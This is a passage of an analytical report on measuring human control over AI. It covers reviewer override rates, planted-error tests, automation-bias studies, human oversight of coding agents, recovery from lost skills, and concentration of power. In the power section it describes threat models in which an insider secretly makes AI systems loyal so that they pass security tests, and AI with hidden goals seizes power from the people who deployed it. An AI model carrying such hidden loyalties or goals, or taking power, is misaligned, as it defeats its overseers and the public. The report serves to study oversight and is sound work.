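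| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good AI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Overrides at random, with good AI | 20 | 20 | 0 or 1 | about 39 |
| Mostly passive, with poor AI | 200 | 20 | 20 | 180 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 2%. The random reviewer leaves more wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone, and the passive reviewer misses 90% of the errors.

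A low override rate can be appropriate when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), so a pathologist who overrode 10% of the predictions would mostly have overruled correct ones.

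Pathologists did worse with AI than without it in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Pathologists probably caught fewer than 90% of the 120 wrong AI answers they saw. Counting only those 12 as misses gives 90%, but the 12 appear to leave out cases that a pathologist would have got wrong without AI.

Override rates also depend on how much work an override takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A company that lets staff approve with one click but requires a written justification for overrides could therefore lower its override rate without the AI getting any better.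 Both laws cover a reviewer's ability or authority to override, but neither limits how much effort an override takes.

Boudreaux cares mostly about the trend in the override rate, which avoids some of these problems because a company's forms and staff may stay the same from year to year. But the AI changes, so a fall from 5% to 2% could mean that the software made fewer mistakes or that the reviewers stopped checking. Finding out which would require an independent estimate of the error rate. Setting a minimum override rate would be worse, since reviewers could meet it by reversing a few harmless cases every week.

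### Planted errors

A more direct method is to insert recommendations that the testers know are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has used this approach for years. The X-ray software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices.

The best-known example with AI is a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong:

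| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, but the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to resist a wrong suggestion. An employer who checked only routine results would have seen little reason to prefer the very experienced readers.

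The comparison is with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading, so part of the gap may reflect the help that correct suggestions gave. But wrong advice also seems to reduce accuracy. In a separate study of 223 health professionals, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely.

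Tests that use planted errors can also mislead. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with 2.3% of predictions in the lung trial. A high error rate could bias the result in either direction. It may make reviewers more careful, in which case reviewers would do worse in real use, but it may also be unfair to people who have good reason to trust the product. Reviewers may also try harder if they know they are being tested.

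The type of error probably matters even more. A test full of obvious mistakes, such as a loan to an applicant aged 150, will make reviewers look good without showing whether they could catch a plausible one. Testers can plant only the errors they think of, so a test may leave out some of the ways a new AI system can fail. If the test takes place during real work, someone has to intercept each planted error that the reviewer misses, or a real applicant will be wrongly refused.

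### Recent experiments on automation bias

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct output, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made hidden errors. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, physiological signals, actions and confidence. Participants who missed the hidden errors were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or produced no evidence that could have revealed the problem. Others found such evidence but misinterpreted it.

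This is a problem for any measure of oversight based on surveys. The same researchers ran an earlier study of 12 people to prepare the experiment, and participants recognised only in retrospect that they had accepted plausible output too easily. If reviewers don't notice their lapses at the time, they will say they are in control when asked.

Other experiments find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged from tissue images whether the percentage of tumour cells was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560).

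The 7% is not comparable with the mammogram figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of the 560 assessments, the same 38 cases would be 27% of its errors. The 7% also leaves out cases where the expert and the AI had the same wrong answer from the start, even though a useful reviewer would have caught those errors.

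*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. It counts cases where someone switched to an AI's wrong answer after initially disagreeing with it. The rate was 9.0% for the public (143 cases) and 3.9% for the cadets (20 cases), which suggests that training or selection helps. But the experiment covers only errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and not errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Missing a defect that an agent didn't flag is closer to an omission, so low error rates in advice experiments may be weak evidence about how well people oversee agents.

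These experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's crowdwork site for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

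This is a good reason not to apply results from crowdworkers to loan officers. However, the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and most of them still did badly. Many real reviewers also resemble the crowdworkers, since they are paid to get through cases quickly and suffer no harm from a wrongful refusal. A reviewer's error rate has to be measured by testing that reviewer's own job.

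### Review time

Review time is most useful for detecting failed oversight. If a file takes at least four minutes to read and a caseworker approves it in ten seconds, the caseworker hasn't reviewed it. A company could apply this test to thousands of decisions a day using only timestamps.

A long review time doesn't show that oversight is effective. The generic checks in *Looks Fine to Me* took time without revealing the silent defects, and recorded time can include breaks. Time is also a poor measure of what a person contributes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. Those with access took 519 seconds per case and scored 76%, compared with 565 seconds and 74% for the others, and neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone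 scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The model is now old, but the physicians who had it benefited little from it despite spending more than eight minutes on each case.

Time limits can also make errors worse without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not change the rate of automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, but made the experts' estimates less accurate when the bias occurred. The analysis is only descriptive because the researchers had to discard part of their data. If the pattern holds, a company that halves the time per case could count the same number of errors as before and not notice that they had become worse.

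### An entropy measure of the human contribution

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much of an outcome comes from the person rather than the machine. Douer and Meyer developed it with autonomous weapons in mind, because several governments promise to keep a human in the loop without specifying how much the human must contribute.

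The measure uses entropy, which is a number for how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. Let Y be the software's recommendation and Z the final decision. The human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before one knows the recommendation and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Whatever the recommendation doesn't explain must have come from the person.

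Suppose software recommends approving half of all loan applications and refusing the other half, and a loan officer follows it 90% of the time in both directions. Overall, half of the applicants get a loan, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The officer's share is 47%. Other officers would get these results:

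| How often the officer follows the software | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show that the formula measures only independence from the software. An officer who ignores the recommendation and flips a coin gets 100%, while one who always does the opposite of the recommendation gets 0%, because the recommendation fully predicts the decision. In this example, the share depends only on the override rate, so it can't distinguish a careful officer from one who decides at random.

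Douer and Meyer's theoretical version excludes the coin flipper because it assumes a rational person who has some evidence of their own, knows how accurate the machine is and combines that evidence with the machine's output as well as possible. Accuracy here means detection sensitivity, which is how well a person or machine can tell two overlapping categories apart. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the human share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The person can have full authority to override the machine and still contribute almost nothing, because a rational person would nearly always accept its output.

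Because the model leaves out time, it also gives the same result whether a weapon fires only after the operator approves (in the loop) or fires unless the operator objects (on the loop). In practice, an operator with five seconds to object is surely in a worse position than one whose approval is required before the weapon fires.

The human share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes differently, for example if the operator is much more worried about hitting civilians. In the model, a large difference raises the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even when the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. This seems to be the most useful result for measuring control, because people most need to influence a decision when the machine's goals differ from theirs.

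In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the theory on 60 students. The students identified defective items by the length of a rectangle on a screen, while a red or green light showed a classification system's result. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped enough to make the task hard. When these students had an accurate system, the theory predicted a human share of 12%, but the measured share was 46%. In the other three combinations of task difficulty and system accuracy, the measured share was within 13 points of the prediction.

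The students who contributed more than the theory recommends also did worse than the system would have done alone. A control index based on the human share would therefore have rated their control at nearly four times the level the theory predicted, even though their extra contribution made the result worse. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving one's goals, and by that definition the students had less control because they insisted on their own judgement. The human share is best understood as a measure of influence. A share near zero strongly suggests that human oversight is nominal, but a high share doesn't show that it is effective.

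### Stepping in without approving every step

The measures so far assume that a person reviews each decision. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, and approving all of them could easily become a reflex. The alternative is for the person to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent may already work this way, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* calls their behaviour a deliberate change of strategy.

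*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) studied how software developers oversee agents and found at least four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. Some of this work prevents errors before anyone could approve or reject them. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even when its user isn't watching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work.

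But interruptions, like overrides, show only that the person did something. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) says that people must be able to find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. A test of this could plant a fault partway through a task and check whether the user stops the agent before the damage is done. Suppose that in 100 such runs the user notices the fault and interrupts the agent 55 times, but only 40 of those interruptions come before the agent sends a payment. The rate of timely intervention is 40%, and the 15 late interruptions would count as successes in an ordinary log. The test also needs runs without faults, to count needless interruptions.

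*Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to testing whether human oversight is effective, and its results are discouraging. People need some sign of trouble to step in at the right moment, and they won't notice silent defects unless they are looking for them. Dhanorkar found that some developers treat passing test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. This saves a lot of time but leaves them unaware of any problems the tests don't cover.

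Longer runs make oversight by intervention harder. Anthropic found that, among the longest-running sessions, the time its coding agent works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Users must either watch for all 45 minutes, which saves them little effort, or rely on an alert. Oversight by intervention can probably work for faults that become visible before they cause lasting harm, but the interruption data provide almost no evidence that it works for other faults.

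### The weighted share with imperfect reviewers

In the earlier case, AI alone decided about 20% of the total weight, or 1,200 of 5,900 units. The 290 decisions that people oversaw carried the other 4,700. Suppose the reviewers catch only 40% of the errors in a planted-error test. If this counts as effective oversight of 40% of the 4,700 units, the remaining 60% (2,820 units) must be added to the 1,200. The weight without effective oversight is then 4,020 of 5,900 units, or about 68%.

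This assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones and do equally well on large and small decisions. The second assumption can greatly affect the result. Suppose the testers plant one error in a copy of each of the 290 decisions and the reviewers catch 116, or 40%. If they catch 76 of the 90 errors in large decisions and 40 of the 200 in small ones, the weight not under effective oversight is 35%. If they catch 16 of the large and 100 of the small, it is 85%. A test should therefore report the catch rate separately for each level of stakes.

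The calculation also treats all 290 decisions as reviews of AI recommendations. If people made some of them without AI, a test with planted AI errors does not apply to those decisions. Giving partial credit is a choice, and someone who considers oversight effective only if it catches at least half of all errors would count none of the 4,700 units, making the result 100%.

Sampling error is a smaller but still noticeable problem. If the 40% comes from 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%, which gives a range of 60% to 76%.

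Even with a perfect test, the rise from 20% to 68% would reflect only a change in measurement, not a loss of control. Measuring a loss requires a baseline, and supervisors may have missed just as many errors when human clerks wrote the recommendations. There is some evidence for this. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person, though other studies have reached different conclusions about how much the source matters.

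If supervisors used to catch 40% of the clerks' errors, switching to AI recommendations has not reduced oversight of these decisions. If they used to catch 70%, the loss is 30% of 4,700 units, or about 24% of the total weight. A company that has already replaced its clerks can't test the old arrangement, but it could give its reviewers a mixture of recommendations written by people and by AI, with the same errors planted in both, and compare the catch rates.

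## Whether delegated functions can be taken back

Reversibility is how quickly, how fully and at what cost people could take back a function delegated to AI, meaning a recurring job such as assessing loans or reading X-rays. They might need to do so if the AI stopped running or they stopped trusting it. A catch rate doesn't capture this, because it measures only whether reviewers can correct individual decisions while AI does the rest of the work. A bank with excellent reviewers may have nobody left who can assess a loan without an AI recommendation.

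### Three meanings of "reversible"

"Reversible" can mean three different things. It can mean that someone can undo a single action, for example by restoring a deleted file. Anthropic used this sense when it estimated that 0.8% of its agents' tool calls were irreversible. The word can also mean that a company can replace one AI supplier with another, or that people can go back to doing the job themselves.

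Only the ability to return a function to people measures human control. Suppose a bank can reverse any loan refusal within a day and has contracts with three AI suppliers, but has no loan officers. It can correct its AI's mistakes and switch suppliers, but it can't decide on loans without AI. Conversely, surgeons who still operate every week could take over from a surgical robot tomorrow, even though nobody can put back an organ the robot removed.

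An organization that can easily switch between AI suppliers may find it harder to return the work to people. A bank with three suppliers, for example, has less reason to pay for human staff as a backup.

### The recovery curve

Let R(t) be the share of a function's former output that people could restore at the former quality within time t of switching the AI off. Plotting R(t) against time gives a recovery curve. The area between the curve and 100% is the total output lost, in months of normal output.

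Take an invented office that used to employ 100 skilled caseworkers. AI now does the work, and the office has kept 20 of them. If it switches the AI off, it can train 10 new caseworkers a month. Output starts at 20% and reaches 100% after 8 months. The shortfall falls steadily from 80% to zero, so it averages 40%, and 8 months at 40% is 3.2 months of lost output. (If trainees could start work only at the end of each month, the loss would be 3.6 months.)

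The result depends heavily on who does the training and on whether the office still has its records:

| What the office has left | Output at the start | Full recovery | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 caseworkers, separate trainers, records | 20% | 8 months | 3.2 months |
| The 20 must teach full-time instead of working | 0% | 8 months | 4.8 months |
| No records for 3 months, but training continues | 0% | 8 months | 4.25 months |
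| No records for 3 months, and no training without them | 0% | 11 months | 6.2 months |
| 5 caseworkers, who can train only 2.5 people a month | 5% | 38 months | 18 months |
| No caseworkers or trainers | 0% | Never, without outside help | No limit |

The top three rows have the same recovery date but different losses, so a single recovery time isn't enough to describe a function. The last few skilled people also matter a great deal. An office cut from 100 staff to 20 can recover within a year. Cutting the remaining 20 to 5 saves far fewer salaries but adds two and a half years to the recovery, assuming that only the original caseworkers can teach.

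Former output can also be the wrong target. If the office now handles ten times as many cases because AI lowered the cost of processing each one, 100 restored caseworkers would cover only a tenth of them. The office would be back to its former output, but its backlog would grow every day. A modeller should therefore report the curve against both former output and current demand.

### Evidence that skills fade

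The curve's starting point depends on how well people still do the work after using AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years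 of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648) (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). On a recovery curve, these doctors would start at about 79% of their former detection rate.

The study was observational, and several other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or shorter appointments could explain the fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of a screening programme, which left the clinics free to take more patients from waiting lists. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting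 the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

One result fits the deskilling explanation poorly. Even when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. This is only a hint, since the gap was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. The Polish team describes its work as hypothesis-generating in its reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics.

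A Norwegian trial tested what happens after AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory:

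| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might then be temporary and disappear once people work without AI again. On the curve, output would start below its former level and recover without retraining. Osmani similarly asks whether such experienced doctors could really lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits.

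The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so practice over those months could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a further study by Okumura and colleagues, with over 4,700 matched cases and three years of follow-up. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. But the study covered one centre, its team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the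 Polish one. On balance, the colonoscopy evidence is compatible with a moderate drop on the first day without AI but gives little support for a lasting loss after months of part-time use.

It also covers only the mild case. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, which is more practice than most people would get after handing over a task. The 80 caseworkers the office let go would get no practice, and their successors would never have learned the job.

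### Hospitals back on paper

Cyberattacks provide rare cases of whole organisations suddenly having to work by hand. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money to unlock them. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, identified 74 such attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local market, using claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The published abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that the number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

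The starting point of about 80% is an average that includes hospitals that never went back to paper, because many attacks caused little or no disruption. The true starting point for hospitals that did go back is probably lower. The return to 100% in three weeks partly reflects technicians repairing computers, so it doesn't show how quickly staff got better at working without them. The definition of R(t) requires the former quality because a count of patients treated would miss the deaths, which were the most serious part of the loss.

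Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024), in *When all computers shut down*, give a more detailed account of one complete shutdown. In October 2021, attackers locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed Israeli hospital. Staff labelled blood tubes by hand, phoned in laboratory results and photographed scans with their smartphones. The study compares the eight weeks after the attack with the same weeks of 2019:

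| Weekly average | 2019 | After the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeries | 243 | 143 | −41% |
| Imaging for outpatients | 2,526 | 2,014 | −20% |
| Emergency room admissions | 2,480 | 2,084 | −16% |
| Heart catheterisations | 26.9 | 27.6 | No significant change |
| Births | 86.3 | 78.6 | No significant change |

The lost surgery adds up to about 3.3 weeks of normal output (41% of eight weeks), and the lost emergency admissions to about 1.3 weeks. This is the same calculation as for the invented office, so the area above a recovery curve can be measured for a real organisation. The results vary so much that a single figure for the whole hospital would mean little.

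But they are an imperfect measure of what staff could do. Managers postponed all elective procedures until they knew that the equipment was safe, and ambulances took patients elsewhere. Staff soon had laptops with access to a national database of patients' health histories. Technicians restored the laboratory system in the first week, the imaging archive in the second and patient records in the fourth. Each repair brought some activity back, so after the first week the curve increasingly measures the recovery of the computer systems.

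Staff accounts help explain what slows a return to manual work. National Nurses United's *Hard Reboot* reports that when a cyberattack disabled the US hospital chain Ascension in 2024, nurses organised a crash course in paper charting because many newer colleagues had never done it. Another Ascension nurse had used paper for about half her career, but she told The Hospitalist, in *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care*, that the old systems for getting orders to other departments "have all gone away". She still had the skill, but the departments had lost a shared routine that training individual staff would not have restored.

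Teaching also takes skilled people away from their work, as in the second row of the office table. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a study of an attack on a trauma centre, where trainee surgeons used to digital systems struggled with manual ones and senior surgeons had to teach them. ASPR TRACIE, a US government service for health emergencies, warns in a guide that a growing number of hospital staff have never used paper records and may never have calculated the rate of a drug drip themselves.

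Some returns to paper go fairly well. After a cyberattack in February 2026, the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) ran an urgent infusion clinic for cancer patients entirely offline. This is UMMC's own account (2026), and a hospital is unlikely to publicise its failures, but it shows that a motivated team can rebuild a function quickly while its members still know how to treat patients.

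The main limit of the hospital evidence is that doctors and nurses had never handed over diagnosis or treatment. The hospitals lost their records, messages and automatic checks, but their staff could still make clinical judgements. A hospital that had delegated diagnosis and treatment to AI would lose that judgement too, and its curve would probably start much lower.

### What resilience rules already require

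Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to plan for losing their technology. They must set recovery time objectives, which are targets for how soon a function should be running again after a disruption, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. If an outside technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs an exit plan for moving the service to another supplier or bringing it in-house. It must test this plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

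These rules mostly concern replacing suppliers, so a bank could meet every target without employing anyone who can assess a loan. "In-house" means away from the supplier, and a bank could comply by running the same kind of model on its own servers. Similarly, a two-hour recovery time usually refers to how soon a backup system takes over.

The tests could still supply data on human control if firms also had staff handle a sample of cases without AI on randomly chosen days. Firms would record how many cases staff finished and how many they got wrong. The Polish clinics came close to this design when they switched AI off on some days. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals have periods of deliberate practice without AI and separately audit performance with and without it. Moon and Boudreaux also call for organisations to benchmark their capacity to restore human decisions.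 At least one US health system already simulates outages by asking clinical staff to leave their computers and chart on paper, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Such exercises would measure only the start of the curve. A day without AI gives R(t) at t = 1 day, and the rest of the curve has to come from estimates of how fast the firm could recruit and train staff. Short tests may also make the firm look more capable than it is, because staff can postpone difficult cases until the AI returns. A nurse at an Ascension hospital in Baltimore told The Baltimore Banner that nurses there had trained for outages lasting hours, but the 2024 attack kept them on printed lists and faxes for four weeks.

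### Barriers other than skill

The recovery curve describes what people could do if they took a function back, but it doesn't show whether they would take it back or whether anyone would let them. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux cites cost and complexity as one reason a loss of human agency could become irreversible. Once an organisation has built AI into many connected decisions, it can't remove one system without rebuilding the others that rely on it.

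Competition can stop a firm from returning a function to people even when people still have the skills to do it. Suppose a decision costs €30 when a caseworker makes it and €3 when AI does. A firm that goes back to caseworkers on its own has to raise its prices or absorb the difference, while its rivals don't. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure, which discourages firms from returning functions to people as well as from keeping people in those functions in the first place. A rule that made every firm use caseworkers would remove the disadvantage, except against foreign competitors, but each decision would still cost €27 more.

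Recovery is also much harder when many organisations need it at once. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom attacked hospitals turned away, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. This may not hold for the most urgent cases. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of cardiac-arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. Neighbours can also help only if their own systems work. If ten offices like the invented one lost the same AI system on the same day and shared one school that trains 10 people a month, each would get one new caseworker a month. Full recovery would take 80 months instead of 8, and each office would lose 32 months of output. Adding up ten separate recovery curves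 would miss the delay caused by sharing the school.

People may also lack the authority to take a function back, and no training programme can overcome that barrier. In the end state that Boudreaux describes, AI systems hold the power to decide and would themselves have to choose to give it back. The same barrier can arise when other people hold that power. If a bank's head office introduces lending software and takes loan decisions away from its branches, the branch managers may still know how to assess a loan, but they can't resume doing it unless head office agrees, and head office may prefer the new arrangement. A useful record of reversibility would therefore name who can order a function's return and what they would lose by doing so.

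### Skills that nobody needs

One could argue that losing a human skill is no loss if AI does the job better, just as few people regret being unable to navigate by the stars. Van de Sande and colleagues make a version of this argument about colonoscopy, comparing AI with calculators and autopilot. They call the change "skill reallocation" because doctors who no longer scan every frame for growths can pay more attention to blind spots and to deciding what to do next.

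The argument is right about many functions. Keeping all 100 caseworkers in the invented office would require 80 extra staff-years a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the office has to do without AI permanently. It would then lose 3.2 months of output from 100 people, or about 27 staff-years, so the expected loss is about 0.27 staff-years a year. Using 80 staff-years to avoid losing 0.27 makes sense only if the work is worth about 300 times the wages paid for it. That might be true of emergency medicine but is surely false of most offices. The office could instead keep its former caseworkers in practice for one day a month. This would take around 4 staff-years a year, and the work would have to be worth only about 15 times the wages.

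But the calculation assumes that people need the skill only when the AI is unavailable. They also need it to notice when the AI is wrong. In the mammogram study, that is when experience helped the radiologists. An office that lets the skill go because the AI is reliable also loses much of its ability to notice when the AI stops being reliable. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this, and consider reallocation unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need if automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

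If control means reliably achieving one's goals, as Chin and colleagues propose, a skill has no value for control in itself. A poor recovery curve then counts as a loss only if an interruption would do serious harm, or if nobody without the skill could judge the AI's work. A modeller would need to record whether either condition holds next to the curve, so that the measure doesn't give forgetting how to file invoices the same weight as forgetting how to deliver babies.

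## How concentrated decision power is

AI can shift power from people to AI systems or from many people to a few. For example, when a bank adopts lending software and moves loan decisions from branch managers to head office, the managers lose control to other people rather than to the software. A measure of how much AI decides would not distinguish these shifts, because it doesn't record who directs the AI.

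### Obedient AI in few hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group or even one person seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. If AI systems did all this work, a leader would no longer need those people to cooperate.

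They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could secretly make its AI systems loyal to them, so that military robots pass their security tests and later act for that person. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, propaganda or hacking.

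In one of their scenarios, a head of state pushes for new military robots to obey his orders during a crisis with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which has priority, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. The head of state can direct them reliably, so this is not loss of control as the EU's Code of Practice defines it, but everyone else has lost a check on his power. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) similarly treat AI's risks to democratic and social systems, including the concentration of power, as distinct from loss of control.

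One safeguard is to train the robots to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues favour such rules but admit that it is hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Robots that could refuse orders would have the veto that soldiers used to have. Some power would lie with the AI systems, or with whoever wrote their rules, so preventing power from shifting to a few people may require accepting that some of it shifts to AI.

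The two shifts could also happen together. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters might unknowingly use AI systems with hidden goals, which could later take power from them. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup would make such a takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. A modeller who treated human coups and AI takeovers as independent would probably underestimate how often one leads to the other.

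All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, which is far beyond what existed when the report came out. Davidson and colleagues also make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power this way. Their report helps in deciding what to measure, but it doesn't estimate how often coups would occur.

### Shares of votes and shares of power

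Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The same formula works for shares of votes, budgets or decisions.

The HHI is a poor measure of power because power often depends on reaching a threshold. If one shareholder has 51% of the votes and another has 49%, the first can decide everything.

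The Banzhaf power index takes thresholds into account. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to argue that a county board in New York State was unfair. A voter is critical to a group if the group has enough votes to win but would lose without that voter. Each voter's index is the number of groups to which they are critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

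Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Three groups can win:

| Winning group | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each. Their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so C has as much power as B despite having one forty-ninth as many votes.

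Moving a vote or two greatly changes the distribution of power but barely affects the HHI:

| Votes of A, B and C | HHI of the votes | Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 4,806 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 4,902 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 4,906 | 1, 0, 0 |

Between the last two rows, A goes from needing an ally to deciding alone, and the HHI rises by less than 0.1%.

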